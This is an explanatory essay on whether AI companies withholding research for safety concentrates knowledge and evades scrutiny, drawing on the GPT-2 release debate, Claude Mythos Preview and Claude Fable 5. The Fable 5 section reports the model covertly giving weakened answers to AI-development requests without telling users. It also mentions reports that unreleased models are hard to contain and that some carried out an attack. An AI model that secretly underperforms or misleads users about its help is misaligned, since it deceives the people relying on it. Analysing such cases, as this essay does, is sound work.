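# Does withholding AI research for safety let large companies control knowledge and avoid scrutiny?

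## What do companies withhold for safety reasons, and what do critics object to?

Publication restraint means withholding, delaying or limiting the release of research or models because release could enable harm. In AI, the issue arises mostly for frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They may hold back a model that could help a novice break into other people's computers, or the details of a weakness in encryption. Academics and independent researchers object that the practice keeps knowledge inside rich companies, stops outsiders from checking what those companies say about their products, and lets the companies decide what counts as dangerous.

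AI researchers have traditionally shared their work openly. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation on how the field shares its work, describes the usual routine, in which researchers train a model, report the result in a conference paper of about eight pages, and upload the code. Often they also upload the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Colleagues can then test whether the model performs as reported, but its makers have no control over later uses and can ask only for a citation. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their leading models this way. Instead, customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back.

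Safety became a prominent reason for withholding AI research in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. By late 2026, companies were withholding much more. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than any they sold, and that people at the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

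### What a company can keep back

A company can withhold a model's weights, the training methods, the data, the details of its tests, the flaws that its models find in other people's software, or the evidence for a claim that a model is safe. It can withhold one of these and still release the others, and the known cases differ considerably in what outsiders can still use.

An early example is Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news because it thought defenders should study what an attacker might use. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recount that the team published the code and the dataset but gave the weights for the larger versions only to researchers who requested them. The team released those weights publicly several months later.

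Anthropic did something like the reverse in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into software. The company gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work and published a long system card, the document in which a company describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release. It was Anthropic's first system card for a model that it was not putting on general sale. The card covers tests on weapons, autonomy and many other subjects, but describes the training data in only a few general lines, as a "proprietary mix" of web text, other datasets and material generated by models. Anthropic gives no safety reason for that vagueness. The card combines ordinary trade secrecy with publication restraint, and readers have to work out which one explains each omission.

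A company can also publish its methods while withholding its findings. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post on the same model, explains how the team searched for software flaws. They put a program in an isolated container, asked the model in one paragraph to find a vulnerability, pointed it first at the files most likely to contain one, and had a second run of the model throw out trivial reports. They also reported that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. They withheld the flaws because over 99% of them had no fix yet. Another laboratory could repeat the procedure with its own model, though not with Mythos Preview.

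Some companies announce a result but withhold how they got it. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google announced an advance in quantum computing but kept its method secret to prevent misuse. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind widely used cryptography. Ferris (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* that they told the US government and are withholding the details.

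Companies sometimes withhold part of their argument that a model, or the way people use it, poses an acceptably low risk. They make this argument in a risk report, which they may publish with passages removed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a version of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that contained five passages missing from the public one. Opus 4.6 was on sale at the time, but only Anthropic and its chosen readers could see the whole argument for its safety. Evaluators also withhold material. METR's review drew partly on tests that it had not released because a model that has seen a test in training may simply remember the answers.

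### The case for restraint

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot retrieve the copies, and safeguards built into the model do not hold for long. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which is itself critical of restricting access, accepts that users can remove these safeguards through further training with very little computing power. A company that withholds a model can still release it later, which favours waiting when the danger is uncertain. But defenders who could have used the model in the meantime cannot recover the lost time.

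The other half of the case for withholding is that some knowledge helps attackers more, or sooner, than it helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe make this argument most carefully. They consider whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession, and then whether the attacker can understand and apply it. Publication therefore matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Who falls in the zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker groups, and model weights help people who could not have paid for the training.

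The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will work on a remedy once they know of the problem, whether an effective remedy exists, and how much time and money it takes to spread. A software vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, so disclosing a flaw after a short delay tends to improve security. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way of deriving a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

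Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse exploits social habits, which, like physical locks, are harder to fix than software. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people's habit of recognising each other by voice can't be patched. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

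Six years later, even their easy case, the quick disclosure of software flaws, looks harder. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, and when Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. The argument for quick disclosure assumes that repair keeps pace with discovery, which it had not done here. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run but acknowledge that attackers could gain it first if companies release such models carelessly. This is a company's forecast about its own product, so it deserves some discount. The backlog is harder to dismiss, because the maintainers who receive the reports can contradict the company's claims about it.

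The 2020 framework has two limits. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only security and explicitly leave out scientific progress, the monitoring of research and civilian control over it, so research could do badly under their framework and still be worth publishing. They also tell researchers to ignore the possibility that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That advice is reasonable if the field can agree on a rule, but a company whose rivals have agreed to nothing may take on the drawbacks of secrecy without getting the protection.

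Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, trace much of the disagreement to beliefs about how large the risks of releasing and withholding research are, whether restricted release works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. They also point out that release has always been a matter of degree. Researchers choose what to release, when, and to whom, and even in 2019 few of them routinely published everything needed for a straightforward replication.

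### The objection as four claims

Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that being less open out of caution could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Critics in 2026 usually treat this concern and three others as a single objection, but it helps to consider them separately.

The first objection is that withholding research concentrates knowledge in the companies that do it. This depends on three premises: the company keeps using what it withholds, this use brings it further knowledge, and outsiders cannot soon get the same thing by their own work. An episode in June 2026 fits the first two. Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class, on general sale, and its system card disclosed that the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable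 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but did not say it would drop them. The third premise is the most open to challenge, because if rivals or academics catch up within months, the company has little more than a head start.

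Critics' second claim is that withholding research prevents outsiders from checking what a company says about its models. To test a statement about a model, an outsider needs either the model or enough detail to repeat the test. If the company supplies neither, and there is no adequate substitute, the public has only the company's word. Carlini and colleagues concede that leaving out technical details made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published digital fingerprints of the withheld documents so that readers can later confirm that nobody has rewritten them. Replies to this criticism always offer some substitute for publication, and the two sides disagree about how good the substitute is.

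Critics also object that withholding research lets a company with a stake in the outcome define what is dangerous. They argue that the company makes the decision itself, that it gains from secrecy in ways unrelated to safety, and that outsiders cannot tell which reason moved it. The first premise was true of Mythos Preview. A footnote in the system card states that the decision to hold the model back did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offer some support for the second. Asked whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research, participants who expected secrecy mentioned competitive advantage in 12 transcripts, scarce computing power in 10, and security or the spread of capabilities in 6. Even that last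 group included a worry about rivals training their own models on the outputs, which is at least partly commercial. These are predictions and don't prove the motive in any actual case, and a danger can be real even when the company has a commercial motive. Giving the decision to someone with less to gain would answer the objection. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions for this purpose, so that laboratories could not cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

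Finally, critics argue that restraint weakens accountability. Outsiders can hold a company to account only if they know what it did and have the power to respond. Critics say restraint removes that knowledge and no law or contract restores it. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are sympathetic to restraint, acknowledge that openness gives outsiders some view of what laboratories are working on. The problem is most serious for models that companies use only internally. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that if a company does not trust a model with the public, it should not trust that model to build its successor, and proposes at least 90 days of public use first. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, but did not propose the same remedy.

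Publication is not the only route to accountability, however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to industries in which independent auditors read confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Such arrangements have a vocabulary of their own:

- Trusted access means giving a withheld model or finding to vetted people under conditions, instead of publishing it.
- External review is the examination of a company's claims by people it does not employ. An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside the company with access to its internal systems.
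- A redaction right lets the company remove passages from a reviewer's report before publication. A veto right lets it stop the report altogether.
- A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith.

The four claims are separate, and a reply to one may not answer another. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Few people can use that model, so the first claim has some force, but any competent mathematician can check the proof. It is harder to establish how much of the work the model did unaided. Opus 4.6, by contrast, was on sale, but part of the safety argument was missing. If a company decided alone what to hide and then disclosed all of it a few months later, that would largely answer the second claim but not the third. A regulator with full access could hold a company to account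 even if rivals and universities learned nothing.

Critics differ in what they object to. Open-model researchers, startups and digital-rights advocates mostly object to the concentration of power. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), for example, discusses what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. Security specialists complain more that they can't run their own tests, and The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026) reports that some faulted Anthropic for not sharing Mythos with more researchers. The suspicion that safety is a cover for monopoly comes largely from policy people such as Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. Would-be auditors and outside safety researchers care most about accountability.

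## What did the GPT-2 dispute of 2019 show?

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several paragraphs in the same style. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a much smaller version to the public. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and the released one had 124 million. OpenAI also published a technical paper and the code for generating text, but withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the dataset.

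OpenAI feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The misuses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing. It did not estimate how likely any of these misuses was, or how much more harm the full model could do than the small one. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It also knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the implications.

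Shevlane later interviewed OpenAI staff, identified by pseudonyms, about how they decided to withhold GPT-2. One senior member remembered generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport, and said people had warned against releasing the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The same person said that withholding the model was partly symbolic, because staff wanted to change the field's publishing habits before models became dangerous enough for those habits to matter. Staff had also noticed a Google blog post from January 2019 that described writing realistic long articles as an exciting use for a similar model, and they wanted to frame the subject first. The symbolic reason would have applied even if GPT-2 was harmless, which made the decision hard to judge by the model's dangers alone.

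### The arguments for release

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, responded later that month. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to how OpenAI did it. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without a rigorous assessment, and had let a few journalists, but not academics, try the full model. Independent researchers therefore could not study the risks or look for remedies, although powerful organisations could build an equivalent model themselves. EFF also worried about the precedent, because companies already had commercial reasons to keep data and code private, and the field's habit of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish.

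EFF also objected to OpenAI calling its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security researchers' term for publishing a software flaw once the vendor has fixed it. EFF pointed out that no vendor could fix fake news and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. It wanted academics to have the full model and a wider group to make such decisions, because it doubted that one organisation could assess its own work objectively.

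Giving academics access to a model also created a risk that copies would leak. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that when researchers asked for the fake-news model's larger weights, he vetted them by searching for their names on Google.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at an online AI magazine, argued for full release of GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. In his view, deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs when few people knew about photo editing, but Photoshop has done little damage because everybody has heard of it. Zhang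 also thought that readers needed the model to check OpenAI's account of it. They might trust OpenAI, but other laboratories would exaggerate. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

Zhang's case relied partly on the poor quality of GPT-2's writing. In OpenAI's showcase story, for instance, the unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. But according to a correction in his essay, he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and the right ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's hand-picked examples.

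In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), who would object to Anthropic's hidden limits seven years later, estimated the cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he assumed 80 chips. At the rental prices of the time, that was about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but a small research group could not. Withholding the model would therefore exclude many of the people who might build defences but barely hinder the most serious attackers. Howard still valued the few months of warning that a delay would give, and when asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he answered, "Frankly, I don't know."

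### The defence, and how researchers reacted

The same magazine published a reply by Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, titled *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He was mainly concerned about astroturfing, in which a company or government fakes popular support. When somebody flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with false comments against net neutrality, their near-identical wording exposed them as fake. A model like GPT-2 could write each comment differently at almost no cost. Zelikman did not think public awareness would protect people from generated text as well as it had from Photoshop, because people communicate mostly in words. Readers could protect themselves only by giving up things like anonymity or open forums where strangers talk.

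He conceded that corporations and governments could build their own version, and expected a copy to appear online within a few months. He thought the case was more useful as practice, because researchers and lawmakers needed to work out rules on an example with limited consequences before a more dangerous one arrived. He also thought that OpenAI should probably give the model to some non-profit institutions, under contract and for specific research, which was close to EFF's position.

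Many researchers were less patient. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score for predicting words in Wikipedia articles by 0.8, and added, "So it's dangerous now." Others suspected a publicity stunt, and Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, conceded in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that outsiders could not rule this out. Shevlane attributes some of the hostility to how the field awards credit. A laboratory that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is new and powerful, and university researchers already felt that company laboratories got more attention than they deserved.

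The dispute was also about expertise. Many AI researchers thought the safety of GPT-2 was a research question they could answer by testing the model. A member of OpenAI's policy team replied that AI researchers could help detect machine-written text but had no idea how somebody might use it to topple a government in East Africa. One doctoral student at Berkeley favoured open testing but acknowledged that by the time researchers have established that a model can be misused, everyone has a copy.

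Some of Shevlane's interviewees denied that there was any trade-off. The most senior researcher at one large corporate laboratory could not imagine building a model that did more harm than good, reasoning that knowledge is beneficial in the end. Shevlane objects that a trained model is also a tool, and that readers learn rather little from its weights about why it works, since even its makers can't interpret most of them.

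### From partial to full release

OpenAI called its approach "staged release" only in May 2019, when it published a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It judged this version substantially less risky than the full model and believed that many others could already train something similar. It also released a large collection of text generated by all four sizes of GPT-2, for people working on detecting such text.

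OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on 20 August. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had found no misuse of the smaller versions and several good uses, including tools that complete code. On 5 November it released the weights of the full model. OpenAI explained that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version, and that there was still no strong evidence of misuse. Other groups had released larger models in the meantime, but OpenAI wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It called this its original plan, though the February announcement had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

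Several companies followed OpenAI in withholding models. Hugging Face, which normally shared its models, held back its larger version of GPT-2, and the Israeli company AI21 did the same, although it thought the fake-news risk was exaggerated. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, explained the possible misuses to him but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that the field needed a norm of letting people take their time. Leahy kept his model private, and it turned out to be much weaker than he had believed.

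Salesforce, by contrast, published a slightly larger model in September. Salesforce wrote in its paper that it had sought outside review from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations. Shevlane found that the partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions, which Salesforce answered privately and declined to show him. Although the model was public, outsiders could not examine why the company thought it was safe.

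### The Brown replication

Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University put a rival 1.5-billion-parameter model online. They were finishing or had just finished master's degrees, and had never worked on language models. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted training code that the Grover team had published. OpenAI had not released its dataset, so they rebuilt it from the description in OpenAI's paper, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, then removing duplicates, very short pages and text in other languages. On most standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

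They put the computing cost at about $50,000, close to Howard's guess. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project used about $500,000 worth of computing time on ten attempts, the first of which was the best, and that a patient person could have managed with less than $10,000. Google supplied the time for free. Gokaslan said that Google wanted researchers to write papers using its chips, and that it asked the pair to publish quietly because Leahy, whom it had also sponsored, had attracted too much attention.

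Copying GPT-2 was limited more by money than by expertise, unless a sponsor could be found. A sponsor with chips to promote had no particular reason to care about OpenAI's schedule. Both the Brown pair and the Grover team had first wanted to study GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI gave the Brown pair no access and offered the Grover team only a limited demonstration of a smaller version. By restricting access, OpenAI therefore helped to produce the copies that undercut it. Shevlane still calls the staged release a partial success, because roughly four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something comparable to the full model.

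OpenAI kept the dataset private even after releasing the full weights in November. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that OpenAI never published it, and that the students' substitute was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face's site in early 2023. With the full weights public, fear of misuse was no longer a strong reason to keep the data secret, and OpenAI gave no other reason in its November announcement.

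### What OpenAI learned about misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's follow-up report, gives the fullest account of how the company monitored misuse of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into people with little skill, people who could program a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. They watched forums where the first two groups might gather. A few users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding and wrote no code, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's own warning seems to have caused much of the malicious interest they found.

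OpenAI could say much less about states. Several governments had experimented with language models, and the company had no good way to find out how they used them.

OpenAI also gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions. Some received the model under a non-commercial contract, while others could only request text from it through a secure interface. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. Readers often noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda. Groups at two other universities studied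 bias and detection.

The partners did useful work, and the Cornell scores directly informed the November decision, but four groups could not do what the wider field might have done. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that in April a colleague had "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how little research they had to base their decisions on. The defences were not ready by November either. In August, OpenAI thought that a working detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but the one it published with the full model was right about 95% of the time. It released the model anyway, having accepted that motivated people could build their own.

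### What the case can support

The critics were right that OpenAI had offered little evidence of danger. Its later monitoring does not settle whether the danger was real, since the public had only the smaller versions for most of 2019 and OpenAI couldn't observe the best-equipped attackers. Still, comparable models were freely available from late August, and by November OpenAI had seen no clear harm from them. People continued to disagree about whether the delay had been worthwhile. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that withholding the model had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought the delay wasn't much use because GPT-2 was too easy to copy, but she saw some value in the precedent.

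However, practising on a weak example may lead people to take the next warning less seriously. Willison (2024) discussed Clark's account of the episode and noted the problem with using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

The GPT-2 dispute does not show that later warnings are also exaggerated. Zhang's argument for release depended on the feared harm being persuasion. He explicitly excluded sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies, and a model that breaks into software is closer to those, because public awareness does not repair a software flaw. Later warnings can also have better evidence behind them. In February 2019, nobody outside OpenAI could check anything comparable to the flaw reports from Claude Mythos Preview.

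It is just as hard to generalize to later models from how cheaply GPT-2 was replicated. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the following year, took over 100 times as much computing power. The pair from Brown also relied on a published description of the model, another team's training code and OpenAI's own tool for encoding text. Frontier companies now publish much less about how they train their models, so even an outsider with enough computing power would have less to work from.

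## Does restraint concentrate knowledge in large companies?

When a company withholds a model, its staff can still use it to write code, test ideas and build a successor. Everyone else must do without or pay to build their own, which a rich rival can afford but a university usually can't.

### A worked example

How many people the company shuts out depends on how much it costs to build an equivalent of the withheld model. Suppose a student has $5,000, a university group has $500,000 and a rival firm has $1 billion. Suppose also that an equivalent costs either $50,000, which is about what Howard guessed for GPT-2, or $100 million. People who want to misuse the model have budgets too, so the table pairs each researcher with a misuser who has the same budget.

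| Invented budget | Honest user | Misuser | If a copy costs $50,000 | If a copy costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Student | Lone fraudster | Neither can build it | Neither can build it |
| $500,000 | University group | Criminal gang | Both can build it | Neither can build it |
| $1 billion | Rival firm | Hostile state | Both can build it | Both can build it |

Withholding a model protects the public only from misusers who can't afford to reproduce it, and it also shuts out every honest researcher with the same budget limits. Governments and rival companies can afford to reproduce the model, so they get it either way.

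When the cost rises from $50,000 to $100 million, only the middle row changes. The public gains protection from the gang but loses whatever the university group would have found out. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm the model could do. If it could help somebody make a pathogen, the harm from one gang might outweigh the findings of a hundred university groups, but that probably wouldn't be true if the worst it could do was write fake product reviews.

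Theft lowers the barrier for dishonest people. If the gang could bribe an employee to copy the weights for $400,000, it would have the model at either price, and the university group still would not. A sponsor can lower the barrier for honest people if they can find one, as Google did for the Brown pair who replicated GPT-2.

Costs also fall over time. If the $100 million price halved every year, the university group could afford a copy after nearly eight years. If it fell tenfold every year, the group would wait a little over two years. The gang could afford a copy on the same day, so the protection against the gang would end when the university group's exclusion did. By then the company would be using newer models.

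### Howard's general argument

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) stated the argument in general terms. He was arguing against proposals to license the development of powerful models, but most of his reasoning also applies to companies that voluntarily withhold models.

Howard assumed that nobody can build a general-purpose model that can't be used for harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. Anyone who wants to be certain that the public won't misuse a model must therefore withhold the model itself and offer only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full version. They can train it further for a particular task, study its internal activity, change its weights, and use it to improve the data and methods for the next model. Howard expected this loop to make the biggest companies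 bigger and to leave even the governments that regulate them knowing less than the companies do.

People who wanted power would then try to get full access any way they could. Some would steal the weights. Others would train their own model for "$100m or so", which Howard thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies and most governments could afford. Others would look for jobs in the companies or government departments that controlled access. Howard preferred open models, with regulation of dangerous uses, because many more people could then work on defences.

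Howard also calls control futile, partly because volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train models together. This fits badly with the rest of the essay, because if volunteers could train a frontier model that way, the $100 million barrier would not keep poorer researchers out for long, and the concentration he feared would not last. His argument works only if control fails against the rich and the ruthless but holds against everyone else. That is possible, as the example shows, but only if pooled computers remain a poor substitute for what a large company can buy.

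Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because models do harm only when they are used. But companies use their models while still developing them. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That counts against Howard's claim, and equally against the assumption that a model is harmless if it hasn't been released.

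### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a model with the same weights. Only vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. When a customer asked Fable about hacking, biology or chemistry, or tried to distill it by training another model on its answers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the customer was told of the change.

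Anthropic treated help with building frontier models differently. Willison (2026) quotes the system card's original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. It covered requests about, for example, systems for a model's first and largest round of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. For these requests, Anthropic would weaken Fable's answers without telling the customer or switching them to another model. It would do this by altering the customer's request, steering the model's internal activity, or retraining a small share of its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

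Those figures are low overall, but the few customers affected were affected often. If these organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened at least 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, so the true share was likely lower. Still, these customers were trying to build their own advanced models. OpenAI and Google already had strong models, so they could manage without Fable more easily than a startup or an open-model group.

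Anthropic's *System Card* (2026, revised 11 June) gives the pace of AI development as the reason. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who were building equally risky systems, perhaps with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would also hold back the people most willing to break those terms.

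This reason applies to careless rivals, but it does not explain why a careful developer should also get worse answers. Anthropic was setting up a programme to give vetted users the unrestricted biology capabilities, but it mentions nothing similar in its description of the limits on AI development. The company also did not hold itself to the same limit, since its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before release.

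Critics objected to both the secrecy and the limits themselves. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, made both objections in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic had the right to filter requests openly, even if the filters were irritating. But he asked why AI development was the one subject without a visible filter, and concluded that this measure had much more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. He considered a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user to be misaligned, meaning that it does not do what people intend. He said he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work.

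*Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, quotes Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, as calling the hidden limits "shockingly hostile". Goldman also quotes Ball as saying that they greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that would become "a bit dumb" when somebody working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the project. He said that concentrating such capabilities slows science. Anthropic maintained that the limits were narrow and would not affect most AI research.

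Howard drew the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's premise. In a Twitter thread that Willison reproduced, he proposed that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everybody else should have access to it. He thought that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but the second-best laboratory could still advance it by using the leading model to build a better one. The rule would still narrow the gap between laboratories, which Anthropic's limits widened. Howard himself did not want AI development to slow down. Willison also quotes his clarification that he meant the rule for people who do and who own the best model.

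Anthropic dropped the secrecy almost immediately. On 10 June a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Users can now see when a flagged request is sent to Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason. The company warned that the new filters might flag more harmless requests. One heading in the revised system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards", which is closer to Lambert's account than to the company's stated reason. But a heading is weak evidence of motive, and the phrase may only refer to the terms of service.

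The limits themselves remained, and people disagreed about whether they were acceptable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called hiding them a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had every right to stop others from building frontier models with Fable, even if its motive was partly commercial. *Behold Mythos!* compares the visible limits to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write competing programs. Mowshowitz may be right about what a company is entitled to do, but that doesn't answer the claim about concentration, because a legitimate restriction can still keep an advantage with the company that imposes it.

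The size of that advantage is less clear. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 was well below the level of its human engineers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's research pace. A smaller speed-up would still be useful, and outsiders can't easily check a company's measurements of its own progress. But if the report was accurate, Howard's loop was running slowly at the time. Mills reported in November that recent advances in unreleased models, including in AI research, had shocked researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the June assessment may be out of date.

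### Models that never go on sale

A customer who gets a weakened answer from Fable can still use most of the model's capabilities, whereas outsiders can't use a company's best model at all if it is kept entirely for internal use.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether they expected this. They invited 182 and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other businesses and non-profits.

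Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would vary, for example with a company's culture or government intervention.

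One participant who gave scarce computing power as a reason for secrecy said that $100,000 worth of computing might do AI research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. A company in that position would gain more by using its computers for research than by renting them to customers at close to the usual price. It would therefore have a reason to withhold a model even if the model were perfectly safe.

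Participants who expected release also mostly pointed to money, and financial pressure came up in ten transcripts. A startup founder said laboratories needed to raise another $20 billion every year and had to show investors growing revenue to get it. Participants in seven transcripts thought governments would step in, and one imagined the FBI raiding a company that kept such a model to itself. A company could also take a middle course by selling a weaker version and keeping the full one. Anthropic did something like this with Fable nine months later.

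The sample was small and not random, and ten participants came through personal networks or recommendations. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The study is more useful for the reasons participants gave than for its percentages. The interviews took place before the events of 2026.

Mills describes a situation closer to what the majority expected, but explains it differently. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer thought the strongest internal models could be released safely. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some wanted companies to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first and sell the models. That makes it harder to treat these employees' safety worries as a cover for monopoly. However,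 the sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the models they described.

Some of the people Mills spoke to favoured keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling products built with them, in fields such as science and mathematics. An outside scientist could then benefit from a discovery but could not query the model that produced it, choose its next problem or study how it works. This arrangement concentrates knowledge to much the same degree whether a company adopts it out of fear or for profit, because either way the company learns from the model and other people learn only what the company decides to sell.

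### Computing power, data and salaries

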